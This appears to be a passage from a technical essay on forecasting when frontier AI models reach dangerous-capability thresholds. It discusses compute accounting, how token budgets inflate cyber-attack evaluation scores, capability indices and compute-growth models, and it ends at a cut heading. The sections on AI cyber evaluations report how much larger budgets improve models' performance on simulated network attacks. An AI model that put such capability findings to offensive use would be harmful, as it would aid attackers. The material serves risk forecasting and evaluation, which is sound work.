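Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining. The model then makes 10 million attempts at programming problems, each 100,000 tokens long. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes another 6, so this stage adds 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 13% of the pretraining compute.

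Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. A model with 500 billion active parameters uses 10²⁴ FLOP to write a trillion tokens of practice text. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that text takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, about a twentieth as much. A forecaster who applies the formula to the small model will count only the training compute.

The training compute reported for a distilled model also leaves out the training of the larger model it learned from. Whether to include it depends on the question. A company that can already query the larger model doesn't need to train it again, so the smaller figure is the right one for predicting how much compute others need to catch up. The first developer to reach a threshold may have had to train both models, and if so, its total should include both. Adding the larger model's full compute to every model distilled from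 it would count the same training run repeatedly.

A test run of 10 million tokens on the 50-billion-parameter model takes roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP of inference compute, less than a millionth of the pretraining figure. Adding it to training compute would not visibly move the point along the x-axis, even if a larger token budget tripled the model's time horizon. The analysis therefore has to treat inference compute as a separate variable.

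### Adding reinforcement learning to the total

Reinforcement learning uses enough compute to noticeably affect a training total, but its FLOP are not equivalent to pretraining FLOP. One difference is that it uses less of the chips' capacity. In pretraining, chips process long stretches of known text at once. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts one token at a time, and the chips must fetch its parameters from memory at each step, so they spend much of their time waiting. Some attempts also take much longer than others, which can leave chips idle.

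Differences in chip utilization between training and generation distort compute estimates made from chip-hours. Suppose chips reach 40% of their peak speed in training but only 10% when generating. A token that the model generates and then trains on takes 1.3 times the FLOP of a pretraining token, but 2.3 times the chip time. An outsider who assumed 40% throughout would overstate the FLOP used to generate and train on these tokens by 75%.

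Pretraining and reinforcement learning also differ in how much each operation improves the model. If reinforcement learning starts at 2% of pretraining compute and the developer increases it tenfold, total training compute rises by only 18%, or 0.07 orders of magnitude. Once reinforcement learning equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, or 0.74 orders of magnitude. If both increases improved the model equally, the first would look about ten times as effective per order of magnitude of total compute. A trend line fitted while reinforcement learning was a small share of the total would therefore predict far too much progress from later increases.

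Compute figures are also harder to compare when they cover different stages of training. Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes post-training, while an estimate based on parameter count and pretraining tokens does not.

### Ord's argument about information

Toby Ord argues in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning provides far less information per operation than pretraining. Pretraining compares each prediction with the actual next token, which can provide up to about 16 bits of information with a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of the run, because a partly trained model can already predict much of the text.

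In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the model may generate thousands of tokens for each pass-or-fail result. That result carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate, it carries less than half a bit on average.

Ord estimates that attempts took more than 10,000 tokens around the time of o1. This estimate is based partly on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which used about 12,000 tokens on competition mathematics problems. For long software tasks, Ord guesses a million. At these lengths, the information per token is between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of a bit, 30,000 to 3 million times less than in pretraining.

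These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord notes that actual learning may not be proportional to them. A developer can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit per attempt. Some bits are also more useful than others. For a model learning to hack, knowing whether an exploit worked is useful, but the exact wording of a forum comment mostly isn't.

The argument also has to be consistent with how well reinforcement learning has worked. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth, whereas pretraining improves many skills at once. DeepMind's Go program, for example, played Go better than any human but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. If Ord is right, scores will rise quickly on the skills developers train for, but those gains will be weaker evidence of progress in other skills. Hacking is close to the programming tasks that developers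 train on heavily, but advice on laboratory work is harder to check automatically, so a forecaster should hesitate to apply a slope from coding tests to biology.

Capability growth did not slow in the months after Ord's essay. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150.3 for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI. This is a reason not to use Ord's information argument to forecast an imminent slowdown. It doesn't refute the argument, because pretraining at OpenAI also improved faster in 2026, and the index can't separate pretraining gains from post-training gains.

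### Reasoning models on the old compute line

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 allow an unusually clean comparison because they were released within a month of each other and share a base model, so their pretraining compute is the same. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7. On a pretraining axis, R1 is directly above V3, and pretraining compute can't explain the 6.6-point gap.

The Llama 3.1 models give a rough idea of how much more pretraining compute would produce that gap. The largest has about 50 times the compute of the smallest and scores 13.6 points higher. Between the two largest, a 5.8-fold increase in compute adds only 3.5 points. At those rates, a gain of 6.6 points from pretraining alone would take between 7 and 27 times the compute. The index scores are uncertain by several points. The gap also reflects both R1's additional reinforcement learning and its longer reasoning when it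 answers.

The same break appears over time. In data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index rose 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher in September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, which is about nine months of progress at the other models' pace.

This is partly a comparison of two periods, because Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a reasoning model. Anything else that improved after that date therefore contributes to the 14 points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists three changes that arrived within a few months of each other: more inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. The data can't show how much each contributed.

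That earlier report tested eight trend shapes on four measures. The researchers fitted each shape to the early data and checked how well it predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on three measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate.

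On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, with no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working machine learning code, and they can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests developers haven't used reinforcement learning to train models for such restricted conditions. That would fit Ord's view that the gains are narrow. However, the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

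For a fit against pretraining compute, the simplest remedy is to let reasoning models have their own line. A forecaster with very few points can force the two lines to be parallel:

log₁₀(h) = a + s × log₁₀(C) + r × R

R is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for any other, so r is the gap between the two lines. This treats the benefit of reasoning as fixed. The benefit has probably grown, since the frontier has risen faster for reasoning models, and assuming a fixed gap would then put the predicted crossing too late. Fitting only reasoning models avoids that problem but leaves almost no data points with reliable compute figures.

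### What larger token budgets do to cyber scores

Changing the token budget can change a dangerous capability score as much as changing the model does. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private tests with unusually large limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action and response. AISI's setup also condensed the record of earlier work so that long attempts didn't exceed the amount of text the model can handle at once.

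Models released in November 2025 gained more from a larger token budget than older models did, and they could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the models' success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

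AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* finds a similar pattern on simulated networks. It compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On a 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. An attacker can get this improvement without technical skill by buying more tokens.

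GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it five times the tokens, but this result needs more caution. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, so some of the gain may come from the second try. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task will succeed at least once in two tries 51% of the time, even with the same token limit.

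The Decoder reports that Lyptus's researchers see this jump as a sign that they are underestimating the pace of progress. Rerunning one model can't establish that, because older models might have gained just as much, in which case the whole trend would be higher but no steeper. AISI's finding that newer models gain more is better evidence of a steeper trend.

More tokens don't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an anonymized model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking contest problems. But a substantially larger token budget barely raised its success rate, because the model mostly used the extra tokens on unproductive approaches. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest gains may not continue at high budgets for all software tasks.

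A higher score does not always reflect greater skill. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests models on breaking encryption schemes, increased Claude Mythos 5's time per task from two hours to sixteen, and the model's successes in the first tier rose from 42 to 47 out of 49. The extra time mainly let the model build and run its attacks, and did not give it new cryptanalytic ability. That distinction may matter little for a threat forecast, since an attacker with a workable idea and sixteen hours can use the time to carry it out.

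### How a token cap changes the crossing date

AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens keeps its trend comparable and its time horizons measurable, but it understates the capabilities of recent models more than those of older ones. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 was fully reliable on five of the six longest tasks, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

A fixed token cap could become more restrictive as tasks get longer. *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, published by The Decoder, reports that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a human expert would take. Beyond some length, a task won't fit within 2.5 million tokens however skilled the model is, and the trend would flatten for that reason alone. Mythos Preview had a perfect record on AISI's longest tasks under the cap, but those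 tasks take a human at most 12 hours, far less than the 160-hour tasks in the forecast.

The table uses invented horizons for two models released a year apart. The newer model benefits more from a tenfold increase in budget. The last column gives the time the trend takes to rise from the newer model's horizon to 160 hours.

| Token cap | Older model | Newer model | Doubling time | Time to 160 hours |
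|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million for both | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6.0 months | 38 months |
| 25 million for both | 40 minutes | 6 hours | 3.8 months | 18 months |
| 2.5 million, then 25 million | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 3.3 months | 16 months |

Raising the token cap for both models brings the crossing forward by 20 months, mostly because the steeper slope applies to every remaining doubling. The last row mixes two token budgets, as a forecaster would by adding Lyptus's 10.5-hour result to a series measured at 2 million tokens. This makes growth in the testers' budget look like growth in capability.

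### Choosing the budget

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, warn that a low score at a single restrictive inference budget may reflect the test setup instead of the model's ability. Forecasters can respond in several ways, depending on whose capability they want to describe.

A fixed token limit is the natural choice for comparing models, but the software around the model and the rule for counting tokens must also stay the same across the series. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) measured four security agents in five configurations on ten tasks each. Average use ranged from about 1 million to 14.5 million tokens per task, so a cap of 2.5 million would hardly affect the configuration with the lowest use but would cut off the one with the highest use early. The study counted repeated input only once when the system could reuse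 it. A tester who counted it every time would reach the same cap much sooner.

Comparing models at a fixed cost suits forecasts about attackers with limited money, but it is hard to make cost the only limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared security agents under dollar caps, but on a defensive test it also limited them to 250 messages. DeepSeek v4 Flash hit that limit in 8 of 93 attempts with a $2.10 cap and in 14 of 93 with a $4.20 cap, so the larger budget may not have had its full effect. A dollar cap also buys more performance over time. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A trend at fixed cost includes those falling prices, so it is suitable for predicting what $10 will buy an attacker but not for measuring how much the models themselves have improved.

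A time horizon specifies how long people take on a task but not how much a model may spend. METR's proposed "expenditure horizon" avoids choosing a single budget. Testers measure how much a model and a human each improve a result at different levels of spending, and the horizon is the level at which they do equally well. In a trial on training a small language model faster, METR's estimates ranged from zero to about $3,000. The method needs a continuous score, so it doesn't suit hacking tasks that a model simply passes or fails, but it is still useful to compare a token budget with the cost of human work. At the $150 an hour METR assumes for human work in its trial, an eight-hour task costs $1,200. Even with a generous limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, far less than an attacker would pay a person to do the same work.

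If the forecast concerns a state or a well-funded criminal group, the relevant score is the best that anyone can get out of the model. It is hard to know when to stop raising the token budget, since AISI saw no plateau at 100 million tokens. Irregular's cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, offers a stopping rule. Suppose attempts cost $2 each and 5% succeed, so a success costs $40. With a larger budget, attempts cost $10 each and 40% succeed, so a success costs $25. At $50 per attempt and a 50% success rate, a success costs $100. The middle budget is the most economical, though an attacker with a valuable target might still pay for the largest one.

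The tester also has to decide how to divide the tokens. Ten million tokens can be used for one long attempt or four attempts of 2.5 million each. If each short attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of the four will succeed 76% of the time. A long attempt is better for a task that can't be finished in 2.5 million tokens. Counting any success among several attempts is reasonable when an attacker can try repeatedly without being caught, but the resulting scores shouldn't go into the same series as single-attempt scores.

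Where the data allow it, a separate trend for each budget is the best choice, because it shows how much the crossing date depends on the cap. AISI now measures performance over a range of token budgets instead of at one. The forecaster can fit all the results together:

log₂(h) = a + b × t + c × log₁₀(B) + d × t × log₁₀(B)

Here t is the release date in months, B is the token budget, and d is the increase in slope when the token budget is ten times larger. In the first two rows of the table above, the slope rises from 0.17 to 0.26 doublings a month, so d is about 0.1. If d were zero, a larger budget would move the line up without changing its slope.

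Plotting separate trends for different token caps need not require separate test runs. A tester who records how many tokens a model had used at each success can run it once with a cap of 50 million tokens and work out its score at any lower cap, provided the model didn't adjust its approach to the 50-million-token cap. This doesn't help with models that developers have already withdrawn.

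## Using model order or a general capability index

A forecaster without compute figures can use model order or a general capability index, based on models' results on other tests, as the x-axis. Both need only public information. Model order leaves out most of the information a forecast needs. A general capability index keeps more of it, and works best when the forecaster first predicts the index from release date or compute, then uses it to predict the dangerous capability score.

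### Ranking models

The simplest rank is the release sequence, in which the first frontier model is number 1, the next is number 2, and so on. The forecaster fits the logarithm of the time horizon against that number, so the slope is in doublings per release. To get a date, the forecaster also has to predict how often frontier models will come out:

months to crossing = (doublings to crossing / doublings per release) × months between releases

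The gain per release and the interval between releases aren't independent. Suppose a threshold is six doublings away and each release has added one doubling, at six-month intervals. The crossing is then 36 months away. If developers switch to releasing every three months, with half a doubling each time, progress is no faster. But a forecaster who updates the interval and keeps the old gain per release will predict a crossing in 18 months.

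Generation number is the number in the model's name, as in GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI calculates that METR's 50% time horizon rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Those are 5.2 and 4.6 doublings, so the generations look like nearly equal steps. But the releases were also nearly evenly spaced, at just under three years and just under two and a half years apart, so release date explains the pattern too. GPT-6 then arrived in 2026, little more than a year after GPT-5, whereas a forecaster who expected the previous interval to repeat would have predicted January 2028.

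Leaderboard position is the least useful rank for a forecast. The best model is always first, however capable it is, so there is no position at which models become dangerous. Positions also don't show how far apart models are. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their combined benchmark score, or roughly four months of progress at the frontier's pace. Position is still a quick way to check whether the models that lead in general also lead on the test of a dangerous capability.

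### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Three OpenAI models show how much information a rank can omit. The scores below come from an early version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵, or 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 136.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | 150.0 |

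Model order places these three models at equal intervals, although the second came 23 months after the first and the third only five months after the second. The third was also probably trained with less compute than the second.

The two figures for GPT-4.5 conflict. The lower one is from Epoch AI's list of large models, and Epoch appears to have inferred it from benchmark scores. The range is calculated from hardware. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch assumes that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, that gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hardware estimate deserves more weight, since it doesn't depend on the scores that a forecaster wants to explain.

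Epoch gives no training compute figure for GPT-5, so how sure anyone can be that it used less than GPT-4.5 depends on which GPT-4.5 estimate they choose. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-5 was typical, it used much less compute than the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 but may have used as much as the lower estimate.

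Epoch AI attributes the reversal to reasoning methods that made post-training much more productive. With these methods, a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments.

Each whole-number generation of GPT up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the compute of the one before. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch researcher named You estimates that another 100-fold increase after GPT-4 would have required 800,000 H100s running for months. A forecaster who used this pattern to estimate GPT-5's compute would have overestimated it many times over.

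Developers choose the numbers in their models' names. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at a model called GPT-5. If OpenAI had used that name, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have been 11 index points instead of 24.

### The index as an intermediate step

A capability index measures the size of each step. The forecaster can use it to split the forecast into two fits:

index = c × x + d

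log-odds of the dangerous capability score = e × index + f

Here x is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The second line gives the index value at which models reach the threshold, and the first line gives the date or compute at which they reach that index value. This method still requires a choice between date and compute, but the choice affects only the first line.

Splitting the forecast helps most when the dangerous capability test is new. Suppose testers have run a cyber test on 12 models, only three of which were at the frontier. Three points are too few to fit a trend in test scores against date. However, there may be years of frontier scores on the index for fitting index against date, and all 12 models can be used to fit test score against index. Pimpale and colleagues include non-frontier models in the second fit because they expect general ability to relate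 to test scores in the same way for frontier models as for others.

The index has to exclude the test that the forecaster wants to predict. Otherwise the second fit partly uses the score to predict itself.

### Elo, principal components and the ECI

Chatbot Arena shows users two models' answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons. Ratings exist for almost every public frontier model and have no maximum. But a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, and it measures what people like in a chat. In data from Pimpale and colleagues, Google's Gemma 2 2B has an Elo of 1140 and scores 25% on MMLU-Pro, while Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has a lower Elo of 1071 and scores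 40%.

The first principal component is a weighted average of test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, calculated it for 77 models from 21 families on common benchmarks. It accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three components together accounted for about 97%.

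Within each family, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the lines differed between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. An index can therefore put all the models on one trend when compute can't. Ruan and colleagues tested this on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly. They fitted the relationship on models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of larger ones. Three principal components gave much better predictions than compute did.

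They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two sets of agent tasks from weaker models. That is closer to what a forecaster of cyberattacks needs, though they held out very few models. A principal component also stops rising once models reach the maximum score on all the tests in it.

The ECI avoids this by adding harder benchmarks as old ones fill up. Ho and colleagues developed the method behind it, which assumes that

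expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the results together puts two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

Epoch AI sets the scale of its capability index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Because every new result enters the joint fit, a model's score can change even if nobody retests the model. OpenAI's o3 had about 144 points in the early version and has 147 in a later one. All the scores used to fit a trend should therefore come from the same version of the index.

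For METR's time horizons, the second fit works fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. The median for individual benchmarks was 0.62. Their formula is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

and it gives GPT-5, with a C of 2.65, a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes.

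A horizon of 160 hours corresponds to a C of 3.73, which is 1.08 units above GPT-5. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, so the crossing would come about two years after GPT-5, in mid-2027. Their 95% range for the growth rate, 0.45 to 0.67, gives dates between March and December 2027. That range excludes error in the conversion between horizon and C, which is extrapolated here far beyond the horizons of the models it was fitted on. The range also assumes a steady pace, but Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. An index trend therefore depends on its starting date, as a direct trend does.

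### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To check whether progress is speeding up, the company fits two straight lines to index scores over time, one on each side of a break, and compares their slopes. If the index rose by 10 points a year before the break and 15 after it, the slope ratio would be 1.5.

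The internal and public versions of the index can lead to different conclusions about the same model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's scores to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a large jump. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites outside estimates that put the model on the existing trend of Epoch's index. Each version could be accurate for the tests it includes. Few results connect Anthropic's internal tests to the public ones, so a forecaster shouldn't combine scores from the two versions.

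Outsiders also can't check the internal index, because Anthropic published the scores only as a chart. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, had to read the values off that chart before trying to convert them into time horizons.

### A direct test of date against compute

Pimpale and colleagues backtested the axes with and without an index. They sorted 38 models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the first group to predict the second, on the first two to predict the third, and on the first three to predict the fourth. This "expanding window" mimics real forecasting because the fit never uses later models.

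The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models across six benchmarks. An error of 0.10 is 10 percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Date clearly beat compute only with an index, and the route from date through the principal component had the smallest error of all.

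Compute had a smaller error than date across all 38 models (0.102 against 0.146) because it distinguishes between large and small models released at the same time. For example, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B both came out in September 2024, and scored 17% and 56% on MMLU-Pro. A date trend has to predict the same score for both, but a compute trend can predict different scores because the larger model took over 100 times as much compute to train. This advantage shrinks when the date trend is fitted only to frontier models, since that leaves out most small models. Date then has an advantage over compute because it also reflects better methods.

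The evidence for date is still thin. There were few frontier models in each group, so a few bad predictions could account for the 0.197, and the best of the six routes may have come first partly by luck. The two columns also cover slightly different models, because each axis defines frontier models differently. All the models came out between early 2023 and September 2024, and none was a reasoning model.

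The test favored compute in one respect, because the developers had published the size of these models and of their training data. The compute figures were therefore much better than those available for today's closed models, and compute would probably have done worse without them.

### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on agent benchmarks, including Cybench, which tests hacking, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs. They predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. They chose Elo over the principal component because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating.

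The researchers made two forecasts for each benchmark. The low forecast is for models in the researchers' own simple setup, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high forecast also uses the best public results, which often come from setups tuned to the benchmark. The setup matters a lot on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks in the simple setup and 62% in the best public one.

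| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | roughly 80% |

The last column gives Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. In January, the model was at or near the top on both benchmarks. Developers tune their setups, so the high forecast is the fairer comparison. That forecast was about 6 points too high for software and more than 10 points too low for hacking.

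Both forecasts used the same line from date to Elo. If general ability had grown faster or slower than that line, both would have missed in the same direction. At least part of the error must therefore come from the second fit or from differences in setup. The Cybench fit rested on little evidence, since the best model in the simple setup had solved only 20% of the problems. The SWE-bench fit assumed that scores can reach 100%, which would make it overshoot if some tasks are faulty. The researchers also warned that they hadn't allowed for growth in inference compute.

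These results show that a forecast through a general index can be roughly right a year ahead for one skill and too low for a more dangerous one. The uncertainty was also large from the start, with a 95% interval of April 2026 to April 2029 for the date on which Cybench scores would reach 90%. The results don't show that date is a better axis than compute, because Pimpale and colleagues made no compute forecast for these benchmarks. Developers no longer published the compute figures they would have needed.

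### When a general index misses a dangerous skill

The main risk of relying on a general index is that it can miss a jump in a specific dangerous capability, as it would have with Mythos Preview. The outside estimates that Todd cites put the model's general capability on trend, but it was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks.

Elo can miss even larger differences. In the data from Pimpale and colleagues, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is rated 1284 and GPT-4o mini is rated 1274, so users preferred them about equally. In the same simple setup, Claude solved 20% of the Cybench problems and GPT-4o mini solved 5%.

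Some of these gaps persist from one generation to the next. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general ECI with versions of the index for single subjects. Most generations did better at software than their general score implies, and earlier ones did clearly worse at mathematics. A line fitted on all developers' models to predict software scores from the general index would therefore keep underestimating Claude's. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model can have a low ECI but be very capable in its own field. A model trained only for biological design could pass a dangerous threshold without moving the general frontier.

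A forecast based on a general index can also put the crossing too early. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it measured since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, so laboratory skill may rise more slowly than the index suggests.

An index for the relevant field reduces the problem, and Epoch lets users build their own from its benchmarks. Researchers can also use more than one principal component. When Ruan and colleagues predicted agent scores, programming ability carried a lot of weight, and a single general average would dilute it.

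The forecaster should also plot the errors of the second fit against release date. If the newest models keep scoring higher on the dangerous test than the index predicts, the dangerous skill is improving faster than general ability would suggest, and the forecast will put the crossing too late. This check requires testing new models for the dangerous skill, so the index can only supplement those tests.

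## Checking what a date-based forecast assumes about investment

Extending a date trend to 2028 or 2030 assumes that investment in compute keeps growing as it did over the fitted period, or that something else makes up for slower growth. Developers use that compute for final training runs and for the experiments that lead to better methods. Predicting a capability index from release date relies on the same assumption.

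### How horizon growth could follow compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues, who estimated the within-family slope of 0.454, also built a model in which progress depends entirely on compute. It starts from effective compute:

h = F(A × C)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency multiplier from algorithmic progress, and F is the function that turns effective compute into a horizon. Let g stand for growth in OOMs per year, so that g_h is the growth of the horizon, g_C of training compute and g_A of the multiplier. Then

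g_h = s × (g_C + g_A)

where s is the slope of log horizon against log compute when methods stay the same.

The next step explains where better methods come from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of growth, in which research effort produces ideas. They measure the effort by experimental compute, E, which developers spend on test runs:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises over time, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Both λ and β are positive numbers. λ sets how much extra experiments speed up research, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which requires

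g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

where g_E is the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate, g. The result is

g_h = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

If s, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute in OOMs per year also halves the growth rate of the horizon. Compute would then grow twofold a year instead of fourfold, and spending would still be rising.

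Whitfill and colleagues argue that s is constant because horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in their model can happen only if s doesn't change. For OpenAI the two rates were nearly equal, so the horizon grew roughly tenfold for each tenfold increase in research compute. With a slope of 0.454, a tenfold increase in training compute alone would make the horizon only 2.8 times as long. In their model, the rest of the increase comes from better methods that the company found by running more experiments.

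If compute stops growing, the effective compute forecasts based on the estimates from Ho and colleagues have capability still rising at 46% to 69% of its current pace, because they assume that methods improve independently of compute. In the model from Whitfill and colleagues, growth slows toward zero, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of experiments no longer rises to compensate. Past data can't easily show which is right, because experimental compute has grown throughout the period when methods were improving.

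### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues use

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

They reconstructed OpenAI's research compute for 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Converting dollars to FLOP required guesses about which chips the company used, how fully it used them and what it paid. For the years to 2030 they used OpenAI's own spending projections, reported in the press in September 2025. They then kept growth at its 2029–2030 rate and assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep rising at its historical rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

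The 50% horizon then reaches one month of human work in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. The horizon at 80% reliability reaches one month seven years later than the simple trend predicts. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

A one-week horizon at 50% arrives only two years late. But the delay grows to seven years if Whitfill and colleagues use the curve whose slope declines with compute, which fitted their data slightly better. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to modest curvature that is barely detectable in the data.

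Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative, and its dates are now outdated. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of one month of work (167 hours). At the old pace of seven months per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach one month in about May 2028, around when the projected slowdown starts. At the pace METR has measured since 2024, it would reach one month in January 2027, before the slowdown could affect it. The same model's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, so at the old pace the 80% horizon would not reach one month until around 2030, well into the slowdown.

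The forecast also uses data only from OpenAI, which has the longest record of both horizons and compute. Another developer may get more or less capability from each tenfold increase in compute, and the first model to cross a dangerous threshold could come from any developer.

The model also leaves out research labor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by adding OpenAI's staff, which has grown about 1.6-fold a year. With staff included, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human hiring makes little difference. The calculation doesn't cover AI systems that do research themselves. The model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods fast enough to keep accelerating without more chips, because it treats compute as the only bottleneck.

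The assumption of steady horizon growth has also failed since the forecast. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is less than half its doubling time for models since 2019. In this model, horizon growth can speed up that much only if the growth rate of compute also roughly doubles. Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6) shows no such increase. Either experimental compute grew much faster than training compute, or developers found gains that the model doesn't include.

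### When developers replace one input with another

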